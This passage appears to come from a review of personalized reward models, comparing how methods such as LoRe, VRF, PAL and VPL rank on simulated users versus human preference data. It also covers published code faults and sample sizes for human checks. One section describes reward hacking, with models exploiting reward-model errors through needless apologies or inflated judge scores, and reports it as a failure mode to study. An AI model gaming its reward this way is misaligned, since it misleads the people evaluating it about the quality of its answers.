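
All the trained methods in the LoRe experiments, including the shared reward model, received the same embeddings. Any overlap between these embeddings and the judges' would help all of the methods, but it would probably help LoRe most. A reward model usually computes its score as a linear function of its own embedding. If all ten judges used the same embedding as LoRe, every mixture of their scores would also be a linear function of that embedding, and LoRe's formula could match each user exactly.

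Eldagla and colleagues' synthetic users come close to this extreme. Their preferences are linear functions of the same embeddings that RBD and LoRe receive, and the known preferences predict every choice correctly.

### A chatbot that writes for mixtures

Zollo and colleagues also tested personalization on newly written answers. They personalized Llama 3 8B Instruct by putting examples of liked or disliked responses in its prompt. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 new users had one test prompt, and the user's reward model mixture scored Llama's answer.

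In the first experiment, each user had feedback on the five stored prompts most similar to the test prompt. The chatbot saw one, three or five examples, in one of four forms:

- the user's favorite and least favorite responses, labeled as such
- only the favorites
- only the least favorites, labeled as disliked
- only the least favorites, wrongly labeled as liked

Showing only the favorites worked best, but every form, including the wrongly labeled one, beat giving the chatbot no examples. Zollo and colleagues suggest the examples helped because they came from eight models that were all stronger than the chatbot. An 8-billion-parameter model could write better by copying even a user's least favorite answer from GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus.

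Some of the chatbot's improvement is therefore not personalization. The chatbot did better when the least favorites were correctly labeled as disliked, so the labels did carry useful information. But that information could be about general quality, because a response that one user scores lowest may be one that most users score low. Showing the chatbot another user's favorites for the same prompts would be a better check. If those helped just as much, the gain would not depend on the individual user's preferences.

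In the second experiment, each new user had given feedback on five random prompts, which were often irrelevant to the test prompt, so Zollo and colleagues drew on the histories of the benchmark's 10,000 earlier users. They represented each user by the average difference between the embeddings of liked and disliked responses, or by the average embedding of only the liked or only the disliked ones. For each new user, they found the 20 most similar earlier users and chose three responses that those users had liked on prompts similar to the test prompt.

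The best version, which used the difference between liked and disliked responses, slightly beat relying on the user's own five examples. Part of this advantage may come from more relevant prompts, because 20 histories contain 1,000 examples. Testing with histories from 20 random users would show how much that contributes. The way of comparing users still seemed to matter, since the three versions performed differently with equally large pools.

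PersonalLLM also makes similar users unusually easy to find. At α = 0.05, most users have one dominant reward model, so a new user closely resembles roughly a thousand of the 10,000 earlier users. Real users with a similar mix of tastes may be much rarer, in which case methods that search for them would gain less.

### Higher scores without happier people

A method that optimizes a reward model's score more strongly may raise it by exploiting the model's mistakes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model trained on those scores kept apologizing until training collapsed.

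*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this problem grows. Training usually rewards a language model for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from its original behavior. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score/λ)

In an invented example, 98% of a model's replies are ordinary, and both the reward model and the person score them 1. The other 2% contain needless apologies, and the reward model scores those replies 4 while the person scores them 0.

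| Penalty λ | Replies with apologies | Average reward model score | Average score from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.87 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 3.68 | 0.11 |

As the penalty weakens, the model appears better but the person likes it less. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a flawed one can grow exponentially as the penalty weight λ falls or the reward model's errors increase. This can happen without extra training. In their experiments, generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to the theoretical limit.

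If the reward model in the example were a simulated user in PersonalLLM, the benchmark would count the apologies as a success, because the mixture's score defines what that user wants. It would rank a method that optimizes the score strongly above one that optimizes it less, even if people preferred the second method's answers. Zollo and colleagues' experiments run little risk of this, since their chatbot saw at most five examples and was never trained on the scores.

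Averaging several reward models can reduce error if their errors are independent. If all ten had equally large independent errors, weighting them equally would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 68%. At α = 0.05, the typical reduction is only about 16%, because most of a user's weight is on one reward model.

Weighting reward models equally doesn't remove the errors they share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced this kind of exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because all the models in a group made similar mistakes. Groups whose models differed from pretraining onward did better than those whose models differed only in later training, which is encouraging for PersonalLLM because it uses varied base models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language models judged another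 model's answers to math problems. With long training, the judges' scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Noise-free simulated users may hide the problem further. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained language models on rewards learned from annotators' choices. As the models scored higher on those rewards, human annotators liked their answers more at first and then less. Simulated annotators (prompted language models) reproduced the decline only when variability was added to their choices. One likely reason is that inconsistent choices produce a less accurate reward model, with more errors to exploit. A method that learns from a mixture's perfectly consistent choices may therefore seem safer to optimize than it would be with people.

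Conversational simulators have a similar weakness. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports training agents to perform tasks with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, agents earned higher rewards faster but became worse at the tasks when a different model played the user. More varied replies reduced the problem. Researchers using reward model mixtures could develop a method on users built from five of the reward models and test it on users built from the other five. This would catch tricks that work on only some of the reward models, but not tricks that exploit errors all ten share.

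### The case for a matched test

LoRe's formula is a reasonable hypothesis about people. It comes from recommender systems, where a company might have a huge table of users' film ratings with most entries missing. Matrix factorization fills the gaps by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most of the table, and recommender systems have long used it. Bose and colleagues apply the same idea to responses, but there are far too many possible responses to list in a table, so they learn functions that can score any text.

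This history supports the idea of a few shared tastes more than the rest of the formula. When Bose and colleagues describe the recommender version, they let the weights be any numbers. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 when they move to language models. Each film also has ratings from many people, whereas a chatbot's response may have only one reader. On the human preference data that Eldagla and colleagues tested, personal weights on a few basis rewards gave no measurable improvement.

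Testing a method on data that meet its assumptions is also useful. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging a body's interior from electrical measurements, says that a natural first test is to generate and interpret data with the same model. Failure suggests a fault in the program, and the next stage should use an independent model. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise argue that rigorously designed synthetic experiments are essential for understanding what treatment-effect methods can do.

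Wirgin goes further and defends the inverse crime itself. In one of his examples, a wave of a single frequency reflects off a mirror, and the measurement fits many false positions of the mirror as well as the true one. Using the same formula to generate and interpret the data exposes this ambiguity, which a second frequency removes. Reward model mixtures could similarly show whether nine choices are enough to identify a user's weights, or whether very different weights would explain those choices equally well.

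LoRe's success on PersonalLLM is therefore good evidence that it can recover weighted sums of rewards from limited data, but much weaker evidence that it suits people better than PAL or VPL does. A fairer simulated comparison would add users generated from PAL's ideal points, users whose weights change with the prompt, and users who sometimes contradict themselves. If LoRe still came first on the users generated from PAL's ideal points, sharing a formula with the simulated users could no longer explain its lead.

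## Do methods keep their ranking when people replace simulated users?

In published results, the personalization method that ranks first on PersonalLLM's simulated users usually also ranks first on people's choices, but methods in the middle often change places. Many of the differences that determine these rankings are too small to trust, and the same methods can rank differently when another laboratory tests them on the same people's choices.

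Most of this evidence is about reward model mixtures, and it is indirect because the mixtures score PersonalLLM's stored responses, while the people judged Reddit summaries or their own conversations in PRISM. When the ranking of methods changes, the cause may be the switch from simulated users to people, the different task or the different number of choices per user.

### Five methods on three datasets

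Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, VPL, PAL and a single shared reward model on PersonalLLM's mixtures, on TL;DR workers and on PRISM participants. As a baseline, they included a ready-made reward model that was not trained on these users' data. The table gives each method's accuracy at predicting held-out choices, averaged over users who supplied training data and new users, with its rank in parentheses.

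| | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | TL;DR, 100 choices per training user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 93.8% (1) | 96.0% (1) | 65.6% (1) | 71.0% (1) |
| VPL | 86.5% (2) | 92.4% (3) | 62.9% (3) | 61.4% (4) |
| Shared reward model | 86.4% (3) | 93.2% (2) | 60.0% (4) | 62.5% (3) |
| PAL | 85.7% (4) | 91.7% (4) | 64.5% (2) | 64.9% (2) |
| Untrained baseline | 77.3% (5) | 83.2% (5) | 56.8% (5) | 58.0% (5) |

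Of the five methods, LoRe ranks first and the baseline last on both PersonalLLM at α = 0.001 and PRISM. The other three methods, VPL, the shared model and PAL, are in the opposite order on PRISM. Seven of the ten pairs of methods therefore keep their order and three reverse, so Kendall's τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A random order of five methods would match a given ranking at least that well 24% of the time.

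The same calculation for the other combinations gives these values.

| | TL;DR, 100 choices | TL;DR, 150 choices | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 or 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PersonalLLM, α = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TL;DR, 100 choices | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| TL;DR, 150 choices | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

In these experiments, the method rankings on the two human datasets are closer to each other than either is to the rankings in the simulated populations. Most of the difference comes from PAL, which ranks last among the trained methods in every simulated population but second on both human datasets.

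Bose and colleagues attribute some of this to the number of users. They argue that VPL and PAL, which did well with TL;DR's 40 workers, struggle with larger populations such as PersonalLLM's 2,000 users. If so, PAL's rise in rank on TL;DR reflects the size of the population, and a simulation with 40 reward-model mixtures might have predicted it.

PRISM has nearly 1,300 users, so its size can't explain why PAL ranks second there. It holds that rank only because of users who supplied training data, for whom it scored 70.8%. For new users it scored 59.0%, below the shared model's 61.0%, so a company choosing a method for newcomers would rank PAL third on PRISM.

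The middle ranks on PersonalLLM are also uncertain. At α = 0.001, VPL, the shared model and PAL are within 0.8 percentage points of one another, and their accuracies have standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.3 points across 20 random splits. If the three were counted as tied on PersonalLLM, seven pairs would be in the same order and none reversed, which would raise τ with PRISM from 0.4 to 0.7. The average over 20 splits is more precise than the result from a single split, but the splits reuse the same data, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the ranking would change with new users.

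### Which LoRe results are wrong

LoRe's first place on PRISM is doubtful because of the formatting error in its published code. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, the same as a ready-made reward model's.

These figures almost certainly come from PRISM. The ready-made model scored 59.0% on PRISM in their experiments and about 64% on Community Alignment, so only PRISM matches. Eldagla and colleagues also had to discard their first set of PRISM embeddings because of the fault. The fault may not have affected the other datasets, because Bose and colleagues' code prepares TL;DR, PRISM and PersonalLLM with separate scripts.

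How much the fault inflated the published 71.0% is less clear. None of LoRe's published accuracies reaches 98%, and the shared model scored only 62.5% on PRISM, although it used the same embeddings and should also have learned to spot the punctuation. The published experiments may therefore have contained a milder form of the fault than the released code. The correction doesn't include updated results for those experiments.

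If LoRe's PRISM figure dropped to 59% and the other methods' figures stayed the same, LoRe would fall from first to fourth on PRISM, and τ between the PersonalLLM and PRISM rankings would fall from 0.4 to −0.2. This is a rough guide, since the other methods' figures may also be wrong.

Eldagla and colleagues found a second fault, which may have weakened the untrained baseline. The code loaded a column from an internal layer instead of the ready-made reward model's scoring layer. On TL;DR, Bose and colleagues reported 56.8% for the baseline, while *One Adapts to Any* reported 62.6% for what appears to be the same reward model. Without the fault, the baseline might not have ranked last.

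Corrected LoRe did even worse on Community Alignment, scoring 3.2 points below the ready-made model, while RBD scored 3.0 points above it. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to LoRe memorizing its training choices. LoRe predicted 99.5% of those choices but only 61% of new ones, while RBD predicted 72.5% of training choices and 67% of new ones. With a single basis reward, which leaves little room to memorize, LoRe nearly matched the ready-made model.

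LoRe did far better than no personalization on the same researchers' synthetic users, who resemble mixtures of reward models. With two basis rewards, it predicted 89% of their choices, while the ready-made reward model predicted 48% in one run. But on Community Alignment, LoRe with five or more basis rewards did worse than the ready-made model, so a researcher who tested only on the synthetic users would overestimate LoRe's benefit.

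Memorization probably does less harm on the synthetic users because their choices contain no mistakes and follow strong preferences, so a memorized training choice reflects something true about the user. On Community Alignment, memorized choices often reflect a mistake or a detail of one prompt.

### A second laboratory

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) ran the same methods on the same three datasets and added their own, VRF. VRF turns each of a user's choices into a probability distribution over possible tastes and combines these into one distribution for the user. This distribution is narrow when the choices are many and informative.

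VRF then compares the user's distribution with several shared distributions, each belonging to a basis reward function. It gives more weight to functions whose distributions match the user's more closely. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so VRF, like LoRe, predicts scores with the formula that PersonalLLM uses to generate them. During training, VRF learns less from pairs on which a user's basis rewards disagree.

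The table gives the results for six of the methods, averaged over training users and new users. The untrained baseline is a language model that scores a response by the probability it assigns to the text.

| | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |
| Shared reward model | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| Untrained baseline | 58.8% | 54.8% |

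Of the 15 pairs of methods, 13 are in the same order on both datasets. Only the shared model and PAL change places, and PAL and LoRe are tied on PersonalLLM, so τ = (13 − 1)/15 = 0.8. That is much higher than the 0.4 from the LoRe experiments. On TL;DR with 150 choices per training user, PAL again scored slightly higher than the shared model, 61.2% to 60.9%.

The choice of method mattered more with simulated users than with real people. VRF beat the shared model by 4.9 points on PersonalLLM, which uses simulated users, and by 1.7 points on PRISM, which uses real people. If one human choice in five is a mistake, those mistakes alone would shrink a 4.9-point lead to 2.9. The remaining drop to 1.7 could come from weaker individual tastes, less data per person or the change of task.

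Some of VRF's lead on PRISM may come from learning shared tastes better, rather than from adapting to individuals. Lee and colleagues varied how many choices each new PRISM user supplied, and VRF's lead over PAL, its best competitor, was largest with only one choice, at 1.9 points. They conclude that VRF makes good use of scarce data by drawing on patterns in the whole population, but one choice reveals very little about a person's own tastes.

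LoRe's results also suggest that a matching formula doesn't guarantee success. When Lee and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM, it ranked below the shared model, even though its formula matches the mixtures. They trained all of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, while Bose and colleagues trained only a linear layer on the frozen embeddings of a much larger reward model. These implementation choices seem to have mattered more than the formula.

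### Disagreement between laboratories

A τ of 0.4 between simulated users and people seems less alarming given that two laboratories agreed even less when both used simulated users. On PersonalLLM at α = 0.001, Bose and colleagues ranked the five methods, from best to worst, as LoRe, VPL, shared model, PAL and baseline. Lee and colleagues ranked the shared model first, PAL and LoRe joint second, VPL fourth and the baseline last. The τ between these two rankings is only 0.3, although both laboratories drew mixtures from the same ten reward models with the same α.

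Three laboratories have also tested these methods on PRISM.

| | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Shared reward model | 62.5% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Untrained baseline | 58.0% | 59.5% | 54.8% |

The τ between Bose and colleagues' ranking and Lee and colleagues' is 0.6, but each has a τ of only 0.2 with the ranking from *One Adapts to Any*. LoRe ranks first in one column and third in the other two, and PAL ranks second, fourth and first across the three columns.

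The laboratories used different base models and prepared the data differently, so the columns aren't exact repeats. Lee and colleagues, for example, paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses in each interaction. But all three laboratories drew on the same collection of human ratings and still found different methods to be best for people, so there is no consistent human ranking for a simulator to reproduce.

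The 71.0% for LoRe stands out in this table. The two later laboratories found LoRe slightly worse than the shared model on PRISM, and Eldagla and colleagues got about 59% after correcting the code. LoRe most likely has no real advantage on PRISM.

LoRe did somewhat better on TL;DR, which has more data per person. In *One Adapts to Any*, it scored 68.3% with 100 choices per training user, compared with 67.8% for the shared model. This half-point gain is much smaller than the 5.6-point gain in the original paper and is within the range of variation between splits.

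### Ties and the choice of methods

Near-ties limit what τ can show even when a simulator is perfect. Suppose a simulation and a human study both measure two methods, and each measured accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the true gap is g points in both studies, the chance p that one study gets the order right is

p = Φ(g/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The studies agree when both are right or both are wrong. The expected contribution of this pair to τ is the chance of agreement minus the chance of disagreement, which works out as (2p − 1)².

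| True gap in both studies | Chance that one study gets the order right | Expected τ for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64% | 0.08 |
| 1 point | 76% | 0.27 |
| 2 points | 92% | 0.71 |
| 3 points | 98% | 0.93 |

Most gaps between trained methods on PRISM are below two points in the two later studies, so a low τ there would be weak evidence against a simulator. However, two methods tested on the same pairs share some of their error, so their difference is more precise than this calculation assumes. Researchers could report that difference for each split, with a margin of error, and count only pairs of methods that clearly differ on both kinds of user.

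The choice of methods also affects τ. An untrained baseline usually loses to every method trained on the dataset, so including it adds pairs of methods whose order is usually the same on both datasets. A paper's own new method usually wins on every dataset in the paper, because researchers have little reason to publish a method that loses. This is true of LoRe, VRF and the method in *One Adapts to Any*. The table shows how τ between PersonalLLM at α = 0.001 and PRISM changes without these two entries.

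| Methods included | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All those in the tables above | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Without the untrained baseline | 0 | 0.7 |
| Without the paper's own method | 0 | 0.7 |
| Without either | −1 | 0.5 |

The correlation of −1 rests on three methods that are nearly tied on PersonalLLM, so it isn't evidence that mixtures rank methods in reverse order. It does show that the correlation of 0.4 came entirely from LoRe and the baseline. In the second laboratory, some agreement remains among methods that none of the researchers had a stake in.

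By choosing which results to compare, a reader could get almost any value of τ. For example, the methods rank in the same order (LoRe, shared model, VPL, PAL, baseline) in the PersonalLLM results of Bose and colleagues at α = 0.1 and the TL;DR results in *One Adapts to Any*, so τ = 1. To prevent such selection, researchers would have to specify the simulated population, the human dataset and the methods before seeing any results.

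### Choosing between versions of one method

Developers use simulated users more often to choose between versions of the same method than to compare rival methods. Lee and colleagues provide a test of the more common use. They removed or simplified five parts of VRF, one at a time, and measured the result on all three datasets.

| Version of VRF | PersonalLLM, α = 0.001 | TL;DR, 150 choices | PRISM |
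|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Simple average of a user's choices | 94.9% | 62.2% | 61.1% |
| No limit on how far users' distributions can stray | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | 92.6% | 61.1% | 58.2% |
| Nothing to keep the shared distributions apart | 91.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Simpler assumption about the population | 91.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

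The six versions rank similarly on PersonalLLM and PRISM, with a τ of 0.73. The ranking on TL;DR has a τ of only 0.33 with either of the other two. In this case, reward model mixtures predicted the ranking on PRISM better than another set of human judgements did.

The full method ranks first on all three datasets, as expected, since its developers presumably kept the parts that helped. Among the other versions, the rank correlation τ is 0.6 between PersonalLLM and PRISM, and 0 between TL;DR and either one. Several versions differ by less than half a point on TL;DR, so much of its disagreement with the other two datasets could be due to chance.

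This is the most encouraging result for mixtures. A plausible reason is that all six versions share a base model, code and tuning, which avoids the differences between laboratories that disrupt other comparisons. PersonalLLM and PRISM also both involve chatbot responses judged by many users, while TL;DR involves short summaries judged by a few trained workers.

The sizes of the effects were less consistent between the two datasets. Replacing VRF's assumption about the population with a simpler one lowered its score by 3.6 points on PersonalLLM and 1.6 on PRISM. Returning to ordinary Bradley–Terry training lowered it by 2.7 points on PersonalLLM and 3.6 on PRISM. A developer with time to improve only one of these parts would choose differently depending on which users they tested.

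### Large gaps that shrink

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the synthetic P-SOUPS users, on PersonalLLM with each user simulated by a single reward model, and on the five most active TL;DR workers. They trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter language model and varied the amount of training data.

Li and colleagues' personalized reward model, which learns a vector for each user, came first on all three datasets. Separate models for each user came second overall, up to 6% behind. On the simulated users, these two did much better than the rest, and the gap between methods reached 36% when users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, all the methods performed about equally well except retrieval, which put three of the user's most relevant past choices into a language model's prompt.

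Retrieval came last on every dataset, with accuracy close to guessing. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which was probably too weak to infer a user's taste from three examples. A method that barely works will fail with any users, so we can learn little about users from the fact that retrieval stayed in last place.

Dong and colleagues predicted that personalization would help most where users disagree most and a shared model does worst, and the results on all three datasets supported this. The TL;DR result suggests that the choice of method is sometimes not worth much effort, so a developer could first measure how much a service's own users disagree.

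GPO, the meta-learning method, is an example of how a large gain on simulated users can disappear with real people. Dong and colleagues tested how well methods adapt to new PersonalLLM users, given 30 to 300 choices from each. GPO was nearly as accurate as a separate model trained on a user's full data, and far more accurate than the alternatives. Using the model of the most similar existing user was barely more accurate than using the shared model.

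*One Adapts to Any* tested GPO on people with a comparable amount of data. New TL;DR workers supplied 50 choices each, and GPO correctly predicted 68.0% of their other choices, compared with 67.8% for the shared model. On new PRISM users, both scored 64.2%. GPO is good at recognizing which of a few strong patterns a user follows, and a population of eight reward models consists of such patterns. GPO also learned little on P-SOUPS, even with more data, so it would have ranked much lower in a different simulation.

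The side effects of personalization may also differ between simulated users and people. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model separately on each user's choices, then measured its safety and reasoning on RewardBench. Accuracy fell by up to 20% after training on simulated users' choices, but stayed largely stable after training on those of TL;DR workers.

They warn that personalization can make models less safe, which may well be true for people with unusual preferences. But the drop in safety on PersonalLLM could partly be an artifact. If user 8 really is a cost model with the wrong sign, a reward model trained on its choices would learn to prefer harmful answers. Repeating the test without user 8 would show how much of the drop remains.

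### When people judge new answers

All the accuracies above are for stored responses. Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to better answers. GPT-5 mini wrote eight candidates in different styles for each prompt, and each method's reward model picked one. GPT-5.1 then read the PRISM user's profile and judged whether that pick suited the user better than the shared model's, and VRF did best.

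This judge is similar to a persona-prompted user, so the experiment compares one model's predictions with another model's guesses about a person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues found that model judges rated personalized answers higher than human annotators did, so VRF's win rate may be too high. They argue that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

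Shenfeld and colleagues tested their reward factorization method with people, who preferred its answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. On PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues found that the same method scored 94.4% for simulated users who supplied training data but 81.1% for new ones, for whom the shared model scored 90.5%. A developer who relied on the simulated users might have rejected the method for new users.

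The two results don't necessarily conflict. People compared the method's answers with GPT-4o's default answers, while the PersonalLLM test compared the method's predictions with those of a shared model trained on the whole population's choices. Testing whether the ranking holds would require people to compare the method's answers with answers guided by a shared reward model.

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign on simulated users and with 960 people, and it worked with both. But a method can work with both even if the simulation would rank its competitors incorrectly.

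*AlpacaFarm* (2023) is the best-known case for trusting simulated rankings. Its prompted language models ranked training methods much as human annotators did. PRISM-X later found a similar match when persona-prompted simulated users ranked four models. But the methods in *AlpacaFarm* aimed to please annotators on average, so its simulated annotators didn't need to reproduce any particular person's tastes. They could rank the methods correctly if they liked clear and complete answers as much as people did. If Ana prefers a spiritual reply and Ben a secular one, such annotators could be just as pleased with a personalization method that swaps the two replies as with one that gets both right.

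## How can a simulated population be checked against people?

In the published comparisons, reward model mixtures scored different responses from the ones people judged. To compare them on the same responses, a benchmark builder can run PersonalLLM's ten reward models on responses that people have already judged, such as those in PRISM or Community Alignment.

### Fitting weights to real annotators

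The builder standardizes each reward model's scores, then finds the weights that make each annotator's recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. These weights should predict the same person's choices in other conversations better than a single set of weights for everybody does, and better than another annotator's weights do, as in the individual-signal test of Eldagla and colleagues.

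Fitting each person's weights means estimating nine numbers per person, but the median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons. Lee and colleagues object that earlier methods give each user one best estimate and no measure of its uncertainty. Estimation error also makes a fitted population look more varied than the real people are. To measure this effect, the builder can fit each person's weights twice, on separate halves of their choices. If the weights on one reward model have a standard deviation of 0.2 across people and the two fits correlate at 0.25, the real standard deviation is about 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1.

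Nobody seems to have fitted PersonalLLM's ten reward models to people in this way. The closest results come from *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (October 2026). Zhao and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling as a simulator. This method mixes two reward heads, which are simple scoring functions on top of a frozen reward model, and adjusts their weights to fit each person's choices in other conversations.

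| Simulator | Trained on each dataset | PRISM accuracy | Community Alignment accuracy | OvertonBench correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two reward heads | Yes | 69.1% | 44.2% | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned reward model | Yes | 69.5% | 43.6% | 0.43 |
| Ready-made reward model | No | 64.7% | 41.8% | 0.09 |
| Language model prompted with the user's past interactions | No | 63.6% | 42.9% | 0.55 |
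| Same language model without them | No | 62.4% | 38.9% | 0.54 |
| Same language model trained on prediction markets | No | 63.3% | 42.2% | 0.65 |

Random guessing would score 50% on PRISM and about 25% on Community Alignment, where annotators chose among up to four responses. The mixture predicted choices better than the prompted simulators, but only the mixture had been trained on each dataset. Its lead over the ready-made reward model could also come from learning tastes that annotators share.

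The mixture did much worse than the prompted models on OvertonBench, where participants judge how well an answer represents their own view. The prompted models were given what the participant had written about the question. A mixture of reward heads may therefore simulate people's choices between chatbot answers reasonably well, but not their judgments of whether an answer reflects their politics.

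In *One Adapts to Any*, which introduced Meta Reward Modeling, going from one reward head to two helped slightly, and adding more didn't help. PersonalLLM's ten dimensions may therefore be more than PRISM's data can support. The method also predicted only 38% of choices for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, but this is weak evidence that the mixture badly misrepresents some people, because chance could produce a similar figure. If everyone's true accuracy were 65% and each person had ten test choices, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%.

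### Matching noise before disagreement

Annotators can disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ, so the builder should first match how consistently people repeat their own choices. This requires asking some annotators the same questions again after a few days, then setting the Bradley–Terry noise so that simulated users repeat their choices as often as the annotators did. Next, the builder can move the simulated users' weights toward or away from the population average until personalization improves on a shared model by as much as it does with people.

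Disagreement can then serve as a test, because the builder hasn't tuned anything to match it. Community Alignment suits this test, since at least ten people judged each of its shared prompts. The simulated group for each prompt should be the same size as the human group, because larger groups are more likely to include a dissenter. If simulated users still disagree more often than people do, or on different prompts, adjusting the noise won't fix the problem. A builder who tunes all three properties needs a separate group of annotators for the final check.

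### Running the same methods on both populations

The builder should choose the methods, the tuning budget and the main human dataset before seeing any results. The builder should then train each method twice on the same prompts and responses, once with people's choices and once with simulated choices, using the same number of choices per user each time.

To get an interval for τ, the builder resamples the people at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the human ranking. Drawing whole people instead of single choices keeps each person's judgements together. The builder does the same with the simulated users, computes τ, and repeats all of this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. Training each method several times would also show how much the ranking depends on chance in training.

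The interval for τ can be very wide. Suppose four methods rank in the same order in both populations, so τ = 1, but the last three are practically tied among people. The order of those three will then vary from one sample of people to the next. If a sample reverses their order, three of the six pairs agree and three disagree, so τ = 0. The result to report is therefore "τ = 1, with an interval from 0 to 1".

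### How many human comparisons are needed

Suppose two methods predict the same recorded choices, and their accuracies differ by 2 percentage points. Only the cases where exactly one method is right help to separate them. If these make up a share d of all cases and the gap is g, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = 7.85 × d/g²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. With d = 0.2 and g = 0.02, n is about 3,900. If the two methods were tested on separate sets of choices, each would need about 8,900 choices.

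Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because a method that suits Ana on one prompt will tend to suit her on others. With m judgements per person, the required total is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c

where c is the correlation between the two methods' difference on one of a person's judgements and on another. There is no published estimate of c for these methods, so the table shows two possible values. At c = 0.05, one method's lead over the other would vary between people with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

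| Judgements per person | Total needed if c = 0.01 | People | Total needed if c = 0.05 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 10 | 4,300 | 430 | 5,700 | 570 |
| 50 | 5,800 | 120 | 13,500 | 270 |
| 200 | 11,700 | 60 | 43,000 | 215 |

A reasonable plan would be to collect ten judgements each from about 570 people. Collecting more judgements from fewer people soon stops helping. At c = 0.05, TL;DR's 40 workers provide at most as much information about people in general as 40/0.05 = 800 independent comparisons, however many summaries they label. That is too little to establish a 2-point gap for people in general, though their labels may be enough to establish one for those 40 workers.

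These figures assume a gap of 2 points in the recorded choices. If people mistakenly pick the answer they like less in one choice out of five, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.2, and the 3,900 rises to about 10,900. Direct comparisons of newly written answers need even more. If people prefer one method's answers 51% of the time and the other's 49%, every comparison has a winner, so d = 1 and n is about 19,600.

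Researchers can collect fewer human judgements by stopping early. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running score of the evidence for each of two models. Both scores start at 1 and rise or fall with every human judgement. Testing stops when either score reaches 20, which limits the chance of declaring the worse model better to 5%. A language model also picks prompts on which people will probably have a clear preference, and the scores correct for this selection. The full procedure ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the evaluation budget.

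If all prompts were equally informative, the formula of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues implies that detecting a 2-point gap (a 51–49 split) would still take roughly 15,000 judgements on average. The formula also treats judgements as independent once the prompt is known, so a builder who used it would need to collect only a few judgements from each of many people.

### Orderings that survive

The builder should then repeat the simulated half of the experiment with other populations. Combining three values of α, three noise levels and five sets of reward models would give 45 populations. One set could omit the three OpenAssistant models, and another could omit the cost model, whose sign is in doubt. The builder would report an ordering for a pair of methods only if the same method led clearly in all 45 populations. This may leave only two or three orderings from a table of eight methods.

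Results from persona-prompted users show why simulated populations need checking against people. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had simulated clients judge revisions to a service contract. With personas, the clients favored revising the payment and liability terms together over revising liability alone, whichever of three language models was used. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they favored the joint revision by 17 percentage points with personas, but the liability-only revision by 15.5 points without them. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal.

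Zhu and colleagues present such results as hypotheses to test with people. An ordering that holds in all 45 mixture populations is also a hypothesis, because the reward models could share a mistake.

### Predicting outcomes that are already known

Another check is to simulate experiments whose results with people are already known. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 tests of visual designs from an online shop. The shop had shown customers either the old design or a new one, and had measured clicks in 20 tests and subscriptions in the other 20. The researchers wrote 935 personas from anonymized shopping records, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona and rated both designs.

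| | Correct winner, clicks | Correct winner, subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Full personas | 75% | 80% |
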